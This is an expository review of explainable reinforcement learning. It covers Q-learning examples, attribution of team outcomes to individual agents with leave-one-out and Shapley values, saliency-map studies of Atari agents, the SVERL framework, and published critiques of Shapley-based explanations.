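# Explainable reinforcement learning and the attribution of outcomes to individual agents

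## What explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain, and for whom

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Explainable reinforcement learning is the attempt to make the agent's learned behaviour understandable to people. This is needed because the strongest agents usually run on neural networks, and nobody can work out an agent's plan by reading its network's parameters. Interest grew quickly after 2017, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, found little work from before 2017 and collected 189 studies, nearly all from the following five years.

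Most of that work concerns an agent acting alone. Many tasks need a team, though, which raises the further question of which agents were responsible for the team's success or failure.

### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. It starts in cell 1 and can step left or right. When it enters cell 4, it receives a reward of 10 and the run ends. All other steps give no reward. The robot's cell is the state, a step is an action, and one complete run is an episode. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, such as "always step right". Formally, the task is a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state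 and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, following "always step right" from cell 1 gives the reward of 10 on the third step, so the return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

Researchers use two functions to measure how good a situation is under a policy π. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows π. For the policy "always step right", V is 8.1 in cell 1, 9 in cell 2 and 10 in cell 3. In cell 2, stepping right has a Q-value of 9. Stepping left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because it puts the robot back in cell 1 one step later. This is 1.71 less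 than the Q-value of stepping right.

An agent has to discover these numbers. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose that all values start at 0 and α is 0.5. The first run to reach cell 4 changes only the value of stepping right in cell 3, which rises to 5. On a second run straight down the corridor, the value of stepping right in cell 2 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The value of stepping right in cell 1 doesn't change until the third run, because the effect of the reward spreads back only one cell per run.

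A reader can see the corridor's whole policy in six Q-values. In an Atari game, the state is a screen image, and no table could hold every possible image, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values. This leaves no table to read. Bekkemoen argues that methods for explaining image classifiers help only up to a point, because a classifier gets immediate feedback and classifies each image separately. In the corridor, the robot's first step brings no reward and makes sense only because of a reward two steps later, so an explanation of that step has to include the later reward.

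### Three robots and one reward

The example extends to three robots in a larger building. A and B are couriers, and either can carry the parcel. C opens the door to the delivery bay. The team earns 10 when the parcel arrives. A sees its own stretch of corridor but not the door, while C sees the door but not the couriers. Each robot therefore acts on an observation, which covers only part of the state.

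Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, write the general case down like this. At time step t, agent i receives a local observation $o_{t,i}$, and its policy $\pi_i$ picks an action $a_{t,i}$. The actions of all n agents together form the joint action $a_t$, which moves the environment from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. One global reward comes back:

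$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The observation and the action carry an index i. The reward does not, and that is the whole difficulty.

Training algorithms face the same problem. Dividing the team reward so that each agent can learn from its own share is called credit assignment. Chen and colleagues give two reasons not to reuse these shares as explanations. The first is that the shares are a by-product of training and tend to be inaccurate, though this general claim would need checking for each algorithm. The second, which is harder to overcome, is that someone who receives a finished team may have only black-box access to it. They can give an agent an observation and record its action, but cannot see its parameters, its value estimates or the credit the training algorithm assigned.

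They also describe how an answer could be used. A "lazy" agent that contributes little may be holding the team back, and an agent that contributes nearly everything may be a sign that the others have not learned to cooperate. Knowing which agents matter at a given moment also shows where a repair or an attack would be effective.

### Who needs an explanation, and what for

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, by Milani, Topin and colleagues, describes the field's aim as letting practitioners know what agents will do and why. That aim serves several purposes, which don't all require the same explanation.

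Developers want explanations for debugging. Bekkemoen points out that the return an agent maximises in training rarely includes everything that matters in use, because some of it is hard or impossible to write as a formula. An agent can therefore earn a high return and still be faulty. Bekkemoen gives the example of an image classifier that chose labels by a watermark on the picture. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cite image networks that assigned labels with over 99% confidence to pictures no human could recognise. Both examples illustrate hidden faults well, but neither involves an agent acting over time. A developer of the courier team would want to know, for instance, whether C opens the door because a courier is coming or because it has learned to open it every twenty steps.

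For users the issue is trust, which Bekkemoen describes as the willingness to let a system decide on one's behalf. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation agent that sends a driver on a strange detour to avoid congestion, without explaining why. A driver who does not know about the congestion may well ignore this good advice. But an explanation can also lead users to trust a system more than they should. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their review, warn against fluent, plausible rationalisations that are unrelated to how the agent decides. The goal should therefore be warranted trust, which depends on fidelity, the match between an explanation and what drives the policy.

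Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, which can give different results. If the explanation is a simplified copy of the policy, they count how often the copy picks the same action as the original. If it is a list of important features or moments, they disturb those and check whether the agent's performance drops. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this second method as the common approach. For example, a copy of the corridor policy that steps right in cells 1 and 2 but left in cell 3 matches the original in two of the three states, yet never delivers anything.

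Operators and domain specialists oversee the agent and must decide when to intervene. Puiutta and Veith consider power grids and other infrastructure where learned behaviour replaces fixed rules. An operator there needs to know what the agent is about to do and under what conditions it fails, but has little use for the parameter-level detail that might help a developer. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes in its abstract that applications for the general public have diverse audiences, and that in critical situations somebody has to justify what the agent did.

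Explanations that justify an agent's decisions to outsiders serve accountability, and their audience includes regulators and the people the decisions affect. Puiutta and Veith cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, and its "right to explanation" of automated decisions. The passage they quote is a recital in the regulation's preamble, not one of its binding articles, and it concerns decisions about individuals. It would matter for an agent that sets someone's insurance premium. After an accident involving a warehouse robot, the demand for an explanation is more likely to come from an employer, an insurer or a court.

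An explanation that helps one of these groups can be useless to another, so Bekkemoen wants every claim of explainability to be made for a particular audience. In practice this is often not done, since few researchers test their methods on users.

### Kinds of explanation

The most common vocabulary comes from research on explaining classifiers. Puiutta and Veith sort explanations by timing and by scope, and *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, still uses the same terms.

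Explanations can be intrinsic or post-hoc, depending on when they are made. An explanation is intrinsic if the designer has restricted the policy to a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree or a short program, so that the policy is its own explanation. It is post-hoc if a separate procedure produces it after training, for a policy that wasn't built to be readable. This definition is more useful than Puiutta and Veith's description of post-hoc methods as building a second, simpler model of the first. Their description is too narrow because it leaves out one of their own examples, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input image that mattered for a decision but are not models.

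Explanations differ in scope. A global explanation covers the policy's behaviour as a whole, and a local explanation covers a particular decision. For the corridor policy, "The robot always steps right" is a global explanation, and "In cell 2 the robot stepped right because that was worth 9, while stepping left was worth 7.29" is a local one.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different, but papers differ in what they change. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the term for the part of the input that would have to change for the agent to act otherwise. *TREX* emphasizes why the agent took one action rather than another. Chen and colleagues leave the agent's input alone, replace its actions with random ones and measure the change in the team's reward. A user who asks for "the counterfactual" for a robot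 could therefore get a different picture, a different route or a different score, each of which correctly answers a different question.

Puiutta and Veith also report a trade-off between how readable a policy is and how well it predicts or performs. This is plausible as a tendency, but it does not always hold. One of their own examples, PIRL, writes a driving policy as a short program. In a racing simulator, the neural network drove faster laps, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not used in training. Saulières describes a later study by Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in which policies written as equations outperformed seven deep-learning baselines on control tasks. The performance lost by using a readable policy depends on the task and on how performance is measured, for example by lap times or by crashes.

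### How surveys divide the field

Puiutta and Veith covered 15 methods in 2020, and Saulières's survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, reviews more than 250 papers. Almost every survey published between the two classified the field in a new way.

The oldest taxonomy classifies explanations by timing and scope. Critics, most directly Qing and colleagues, object that it includes nothing specific to reinforcement learning, such as rewards or policies.

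The preprint by Milani and colleagues samples 49 papers and introduces three categories of methods. "Feature importance" methods identify what in the current state led to an action. "Learning process and MDP" methods point to past experiences in training, or to components of the decision process such as the reward. "Policy-level" methods describe long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap, because a policy in the form of a program explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. They would sort methods by whether each one explains the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.

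Saulières classifies papers by what they explain and how. In this survey, 176 works explain a policy, 90 explain the choice of an action, and 13 explain a sequence of interactions between agent and environment. A work can belong to more than one group. Half of the policy group, 88 works, make the policy itself readable or build a readable substitute for it. More than half of the action group, 54 works, score features of the state. Saulières suspects that sequences are neglected because the field inherited its approach from work on classifiers, which have a model and single decisions to explain but nothing that corresponds to an episode. The survey counts 238 papers squarely within the field, but only 55 of them compare their explanations with those of another explanation method, which limits the evidence about which methods work better.

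The taxonomies differ widely in how they classify the same methods. Examples include PIRL and reward decomposition, which splits the reward into meaningful parts, such as speed and safety, and shows how an action scores on each. Another is EDGE, from 2021, which identifies the time steps that decided an episode's final reward. In 2022, Heuillet and colleagues used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, to calculate each agent's share of a team's result.

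| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRL (policy as a program) | intrinsic, global | feature importance | policy: surrogate model |
| Reward decomposition | post-hoc, global | learning process and MDP | action: expected outcomes |
| EDGE (decisive time steps) | appeared later | learning process and MDP | sequence: important elements |
| Shapley values for agents | appeared later | out of scope: single agents only | policy: summary, under "SHAP" |

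Puiutta and Veith classify PIRL as intrinsic because the finished program is readable, while Saulières classifies it as a substitute because the search for the program imitates a trained neural network. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who looks for PIRL under only one heading will miss it in one of the two papers.

The bottom row matters most for teams. SHAP is a widely used family of approximations to the Shapley value, and Saulières introduces it as a way to measure how much each feature of a state affects the agent's action. The survey lists six works under SHAP, which it classes as a type of policy summary. Four of them score features. Heuillet and colleagues score agents, and Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez (2023) score the agents' policies and their features together, using a variant of the Shapley value for cases in which a graph limits who can cooperate with whom. The survey's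 appendix notes that the method of Heuillet and colleagues gives the contribution of each agent, but the taxonomy groups the six papers by their shared mathematics and does not include "which agent" among the things a method can explain.

Part of the reason is scope. Milani and colleagues consider only single-agent techniques, and Bekkemoen's selection criteria exclude studies that focus on multi-agent learning. Cheng, Yu and Xing divide methods into feature, state, dataset and model levels, with no level for agents. Saulières does include work on teams, some of which turns each agent's policy into a decision tree or a graph, but those papers explain what the agents do, not which of them was responsible for the result. That survey also stops at 2024, so it misses later papers such as *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), whose reference list contains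 three works on the contribution or importance of individual agents. The literature on this question is small, and the standard surveys make it hard to find.

### The level of the agent

Chen and colleagues divide post-hoc explanations into three levels, one of which concerns individual agents. Observation-level explanations identify the parts of an agent's input that most influenced its decisions, step-level explanations identify the time steps that mattered most for the final reward, and agent-level explanations identify the agents that mattered. Their own method trains a second set of networks to find agents whose actions can be replaced with random ones without losing much reward. They present it as the first to identify important agents at every time step. Heuillet and colleagues had already scored each agent as a whole, but not at each time step.

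In the courier team, an observation-level explanation might show that A turned left because of a sign on the wall. A step-level explanation might single out the moment the door opened. Neither shows how much of the 10 was due to C.

Attributing an outcome to agents uses the same formulas as feature attribution, with agents in place of features, but removing an agent has a different effect from removing a feature. Blanking out a feature of A's input changes what A does next, whereas taking A out of the building changes the situation that B and C face from then on, and therefore their actions.

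Readable policies would also not be enough to show how much each agent matters to the outcome. Suppose A, B and C all follow short programs that anyone can check line by line. In one building a single courier can carry the parcel, and in another it takes two. The programs can be identical in both buildings, yet the team needs A only in the second. An agent's importance depends on its teammates and on the task, so it can't be determined from the agent's policy alone. Someone has to calculate or test what the team achieves without that agent.

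### Two ways to share out a result

To put a number on that, let N be the set of all n agents and call any subset S of them a coalition. Write v(S) for the return that the team can expect when only the agents in S take part. (This is a different function from the state value V.) The simplest score for agent i is leave-one-out, the change in the result when i alone is removed:

$$\Delta_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

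The Shapley value also looks at smaller teams. Let the agents join one at a time, note how much the result changes when i arrives, and average that over all possible orders of arrival. In a formula:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The term in brackets is what i adds by joining coalition S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

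For the couriers, v is 10 if C and at least one courier are present and 0 otherwise. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 |

Leave-one-out gives C a score of 10, because without C the door stays shut. It gives each courier 0, because the other can do the job.

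Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. If only courier A breaks down tonight, the building loses nothing, so 1.67 would be a misleading estimate of that loss. But a manager who scrapped both couriers because each scored zero would lose the entire 10. Leave-one-out considers only the removal of one member from the full team, so it does not capture that A and B cover for each other. The Shapley value does, because it includes the orders in which a courier arrives when C is there and the other courier is not. However, its scores do not correspond to actual events, since no breakdown in this building causes a loss of 1.67.

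The Shapley values of a team always add up to its full result, minus whatever the empty team would earn (here 0). Each row of the table starts with the empty team and adds robots until the team is complete, so every row sums to 10 and the averages must too. Leave-one-out scores also sum to 10 in this example, but that is a coincidence. If there were no door, either courier could deliver alone, and the couriers' leave-one-out scores would both be 0 and their Shapley values both 5. If the door stayed but the parcel were so heavy that it took both couriers, each robot would have a leave-one-out score of 10, for a total of 30, and a Shapley value of 3.33.

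Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes any result gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. The conditions are reasonable for splitting a payment, which is what the theory was for, but we need a further argument to show that a fair split of a payment is also a good explanation of an outcome.

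Computation is a more immediate obstacle, as Chen and colleagues note. For n agents, leave-one-out needs the values of n + 1 teams, while the exact Shapley value needs those of all 2ⁿ coalitions. That is 4 against 8 for three robots, 11 against 1,024 for ten, and 21 against more than a million for twenty. Each value is an average over many episodes. Chen and colleagues use 500 runs to estimate the expected reward of one intact team. At that rate, ten agents would take 5,500 episodes for leave-one-out and 512,000 for exact Shapley values, so in larger teams researchers sample coalitions and accept an approximation.

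Both formulas also assume that v(S) has a definite value, but in a running environment it is undefined until someone decides what an absent agent does. A robot cannot be blanked out like a feature of an image, so the experimenter may take it out of the building, make it stand still or let it act at random, and this choice can change the scores. Suppose that an absent courier stops where it is, in the doorway. The other courier can no longer get through, so the team earns 10 only when all three robots are working. Courier A's Shapley value doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, and its leave-one-out score goes from 0 to 10, although its policy has not changed.

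## Explaining by input features: saliency maps for Atari players and Shapley values for state features

To score a feature of the state, researchers usually remove it and measure how much the agent's output changes. But a network built for full screen images can't run on an image with a missing region, so they have to decide what to put there, just as someone who takes a courier out of a building has to decide what replaces it.

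### Blurring part of the screen

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) replaced part of the game frame with a blurred copy of that part. Their agents use a network with two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor gives each action a number, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into action probabilities. The critic estimates the state value V. The network also has a memory, so its outputs depend on earlier frames as well as the current one.

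To test a location (i, j) on the current frame $I_t$, which measures 80 by 80 pixels, they mix the frame with a blurred copy A of itself:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The mask M is a Gaussian bump that peaks at (i, j) and fades to zero around it, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is the original frame with one blurred spot. If the spot falls on the ball in Pong, the ball is still on the screen but its position is unclear. A grey square would also hide the ball's position, but its edges and colour would add new information to the frame.

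They then run the network on the whole sequence of frames, with only the latest one altered (I′), and compare the logits $\pi_u$ with the originals:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

If three actions have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the smudge changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0, the score is ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 altered frames. The scores are then enlarged to the size of the screen to form the saliency map. Applying the same procedure to the critic's output gives a second map, for the estimated value.

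A saliency map doesn't show the direction of a change, because the formula squares it. A region that pushes the agent towards its chosen action can therefore score the same as one that pushes it away. The score can also be high when the action probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If the smudge raised all three logits by 1, the probabilities would stay the same, but the score would be 1.5, more than twice the score in the example. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

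### From hot spots to strategies

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues watched it play and thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the saliency maps showed that, as the ball approached, the policy's output depended almost entirely on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions, and had overfitted to this one opponent.

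This is plausible, but the method blurs only the current frame, and the network retains information from earlier ones. An agent that used this information to track the ball carefully might also be affected little by blurring the ball in a single frame.

In Space Invaders, the saliency map highlighted one alien before the agent shot it, which suggested that the agent was choosing targets rather than firing at random. In Breakout, a good player tunnels through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The far left of the wall became salient for the critic within 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70, and Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent enters a "tunneling mode".

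They also looked at agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency map showed that the policy depended on the corridors but not on the ghosts. The map didn't explain why, so they checked the reward and found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it.

One experiment tested the saliency maps against a known answer. Agents learned to copy an expert player whose most probable action was encoded in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. For control agents, these pixels held random values. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them because they highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them. This is good evidence that the method can find an input a network depends on, but much weaker evidence for claims about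 aiming or tunnelling, which involve a concept and a plan as well as a place on the screen.

### Moving the bricks

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the inference from where a saliency map highlights to what the agent plans. They first collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Eight of the 46 are from Greydanus and colleagues, including the claims about the kill shot, aiming and tunnelling, and none of the eight had a separate test. Some claims would be hard to disprove with a test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

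Atrey and colleagues' remedy was to restate a claim in a fixed form: a certain concept is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If the claim is right, moving the object on the screen should move the saliency with it. They changed the game's internal state and let the game draw the new frame, whereas a blur produces frames the game could never draw. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made three kinds of saliency map for each: one made by blurring, one by masking whole objects, and one from the network's gradients.

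The hypothesis for Breakout was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims for it. Researchers tested this by shifting the wall of bricks sideways, so that the same tunnel appeared elsewhere. The saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency depended heavily on location, which would not be expected if the agent had a general concept of a tunnel.

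In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may have used the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes altered the agent's reward over time, typically because it died early, while the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same as usual. The agent therefore did depend on the score, as the saliency map suggested, but the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

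To quantify this, they correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For the object maps, the coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. All but one are described in the text as statistically insignificant, but according to the figures in the appendix, three of the four are significant. There is a relationship, but it is weak, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variance.

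The last hypothesis was that the Amidar agent responds to nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to light up on the saliency maps as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away made no significant difference. Atrey and colleagues report the same for the other maps, but their appendix again is less clear-cut and suggests a very weak link rather than none. With the blur, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when close (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32), and moving the enemy with the largest sample had a small significant effect in the expected direction.

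The maps remain valid as measurements after these experiments. If a smudge changes the logits, the logits depend on that region, so the hint-pixel result stands. The experiments undermine the habit of inferring an agent's strategy from the map, but they don't prove that any of the earlier interpretations was false. Atrey and colleagues trained their own agents without memory, whereas those of Greydanus and colleagues had it. In the Breakout test, Atrey and colleagues measured where the saliency went, not where the agent sent the ball, so an agent that aimed at the shifted tunnel without unusual saliency would have failed. They recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses some other way. This seems right to me only in the sense that the Ms. Pac-Man case already illustrates it, since the map led to a suspicion that was settled by checking the reward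 function.

### Action, prediction and outcome

A single pixel rarely means anything, which makes pixels awkward features. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) start from states with a few named features, such as coordinates, and treat the features as the players in a Shapley calculation. They extended this framework, called SVERL, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). Its central point is that a feature's influence on the agent's action, on the return the agent gets, and on someone's estimate of that return are three different things.

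For each of these, the calculation needs a value for every coalition C, the set of features whose values the agent knows. The known values in state s are $s_C$. Other states may share them, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that the agent is in state s′, given $s_C$ and how often its policy π visits each state. The unknown features therefore take their values from states the agent encounters, instead of being replaced by a blur or grey square.

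For behaviour, the value of a coalition is the average probability of action a over the states the agent might be in:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

For a prediction, it is the average of the estimated state values $\hat v^\pi$:

$$\hat v_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

For the outcome, which the 2023 paper calls performance, it is the return that the agent would really collect if it had to act on partial knowledge:

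$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[G \mid S_0 = s\big]$$

Here $\mu_C$ is a policy that uses the averaged probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ in state s and the original policy everywhere else. Each of the three functions then replaces v in the Shapley formula. The outcome version is the most similar to the courier example, where v was also a return.

### A grid with five cells

One of Beechey and colleagues' grids is small enough to work through by hand. Cell 1 is at the bottom left, and cell 2 is to its right. Cell 3 is above cell 2, cell 4 is above cell 3, and the goal is above cell 4. The agent never visits the fifth cell. Each action gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. The agent starts in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability. Its policy is to go east from cell 1 and north from everywhere else, so cells 1 to 4 have values of 6, 7, 8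 and 9, respectively. The features are the coordinates x and y.

Half of all episodes pass through cell 1 and all of them pass through cells 2, 3 and 4, so one visit in seven is to cell 1 and two in seven are to each of the others. When the agent is in cell 1 and both coordinates are hidden, the averaged policy goes east with probability 1/7 and north with probability 6/7. The way north is blocked, but trying it still gives a reward of −1. If the agent goes east with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to reach cell 2, which has a value of 7, so its return is 7 − 1/p, or 0 when p = 1/7.

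If the agent knows x, it can only be in cell 1, and it goes east at once for a return of 6. If it knows only y, it is in cell 1 or cell 2, and cell 2 is twice as likely. It goes east with probability 1/3 and collects 4. The same visit frequencies give the other columns:

| What the agent knows in cell 1 | Probability of going east | Return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
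| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of x | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| Shapley value of y | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

Two features can join in only two orders, so the outcome score of x is ½[(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 4, and that of y is ½[(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)] = 2. The prediction scores of the same features are negative because cell 1 is the furthest from the goal, so learning that the agent is there lowers the prediction. The scores in the last column therefore don't measure usefulness, since x has a negative score even though it is the coordinate the agent most needs.

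In cell 2, y also has a negative outcome score, −0.17. Knowing only that it is in the bottom row makes the agent more likely to go east, which is a mistake in this cell.

### Why earlier Shapley explanations misled

Before SVERL, several researchers had applied SHAP directly to an agent's value function, for example in emergency control of power grids. This explains the function's prediction, but it keeps the policy fixed and so leaves out how an agent with less information would act. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a grid where north is the best action in every cell. The value of going north is 8 in the two bottom cells and 9 in the two above them, an average of 8.5. In a bottom cell, learning y lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y's SHAP score is −0.5. But the agent goes north and collects 8 whatever it knows, so y's outcome score is 0.

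Prediction scores can also miss features that affect the outcome. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position and all nine squares get a prediction score of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block, the outcome scores single out the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose.

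Other researchers had applied SHAP to the policy, which does determine the agent's behaviour. But if the policy outputs the action itself, SHAP has to average actions. If north is coded as 1, east as 2 and south as 3, an even mix of north and south averages to 2, which is east. SVERL avoids this by averaging probabilities. Even a correct explanation of behaviour does not show how a feature affects the outcome. A road sign may be the only reason a car turns left, yet contribute nothing to its journey time if the road to the right is equally short.

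### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

SVERL takes its mathematics from work on classifiers, so criticisms of that work also apply to it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that there is no good way to fill in a missing feature. If its value comes from cases that match the known features, a feature the model never uses can get credit for being correlated with one it does use. If its value is drawn without regard to the known features, the model has to process combinations that never occur, where its output means little. This second problem is also a practical danger. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

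Beechey and colleagues choose the first option, and so avoid impossible states. One of their own examples shows the drawback. A car meets two road signs, one with a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, the other with a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. Since either feature identifies the sign, SVERL gives arrow and distance 0.25 each for the right turn at the first sign. Filling in the missing feature independently would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0, which matches what the car uses, but this requires evaluating the car's behavior at a sign that doesn't exist. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so unused ones are rare. Even if that is so, a developer can't tell from the equal values whether the agent is relying on the arrow or the distance.

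Redundant features are also a problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores of all the others, even though the model's output stays the same. SVERL has this problem too. If the agent in cell 1 is given a second copy of y, its behaviour and returns don't change, but the outcome score of x falls from 4 to 3.33. The two copies of y get 1.33 each, or 2.67 together, whereas y alone had 2. The importance of x therefore depends partly on how the designer encoded the state.

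Kumar and colleagues also question whether additivity, Shapley's condition about two games combined, suits models whose features interact. In their example, a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of zero. Every feature gets the same score, even if one is far larger than the rest, because the expected output is zero whenever any feature is missing. SVERL restates the condition for an agent that switches at random between two policies. But such an agent visits states in different proportions from either policy alone, which changes the averages used to compute its scores. The condition therefore holds for the games as defined, but not necessarily for the switching agent in operation.

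People usually explain an event by contrasting it with something else that might have happened. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley explanation contrasts an output with the average output, which may not correspond to any real case. This is true of SVERL's predictions, since no cell in the grid has a value of 7.71. The objection applies less to the outcome version, because its baseline is the return of a policy that somebody could run, though a poor one that keeps bumping into a wall.

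They also object to averaging over all contrasts when people would select one. If a beetle grows long wings only when it is warm and has at least one of two mutations, people cite the temperature, which is necessary, rather than either mutation. This example has the same structure as the door and the two couriers, so the Shapley value would give the temperature two thirds of the credit. That correctly ranks the temperature first, but it still splits the credit, which people would not do.

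A Shapley value can badly mislead someone who uses it to decide how to act. For a model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where x averages 0 with variance 1, a person with x = 1 gets a score of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. Raising x would lower the score, which is already at its maximum, even though the positive Shapley value seems to suggest that more x would be better. SVERL's outcome scores can be misread in a similar way. The 4 points for x measure how much the agent gains from knowing its x-coordinate, not from being at that coordinate, so they could help someone decide which sensor to repair but not where to move the robot.

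Beechey and colleagues give one example where prediction scores match the right action. In a game with two dice, the goal is a total of at least 10, and the agent may re-roll either die. When the dice show 3 and 6, the 3 has a score of −0.22 and the 6 has a score of +0.23. Across all states, a die's score is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. In this game the agent can change each feature directly and separately, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

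Kumar and colleagues report evidence that data scientists misread SHAP scores and fit stories to them. Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper is an example. It gave a long, plausible explanation of why the y-coordinate contributed more to performance than the x-coordinate in a taxi-driving task. Their 2025 paper acknowledges that the two coordinates had been swapped by accident and that the discussion had looked at only some of the coalitions. Beechey and colleagues now warn that the scores do not reveal causal mechanisms, and they advise users to test any hypothesis they draw from them, much as Atrey and colleagues advised for saliency maps.

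Two later papers go further than Kumar and colleagues. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values are enough to determine the model's output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and that a relevant feature can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. How often this happens in practice is still unknown.

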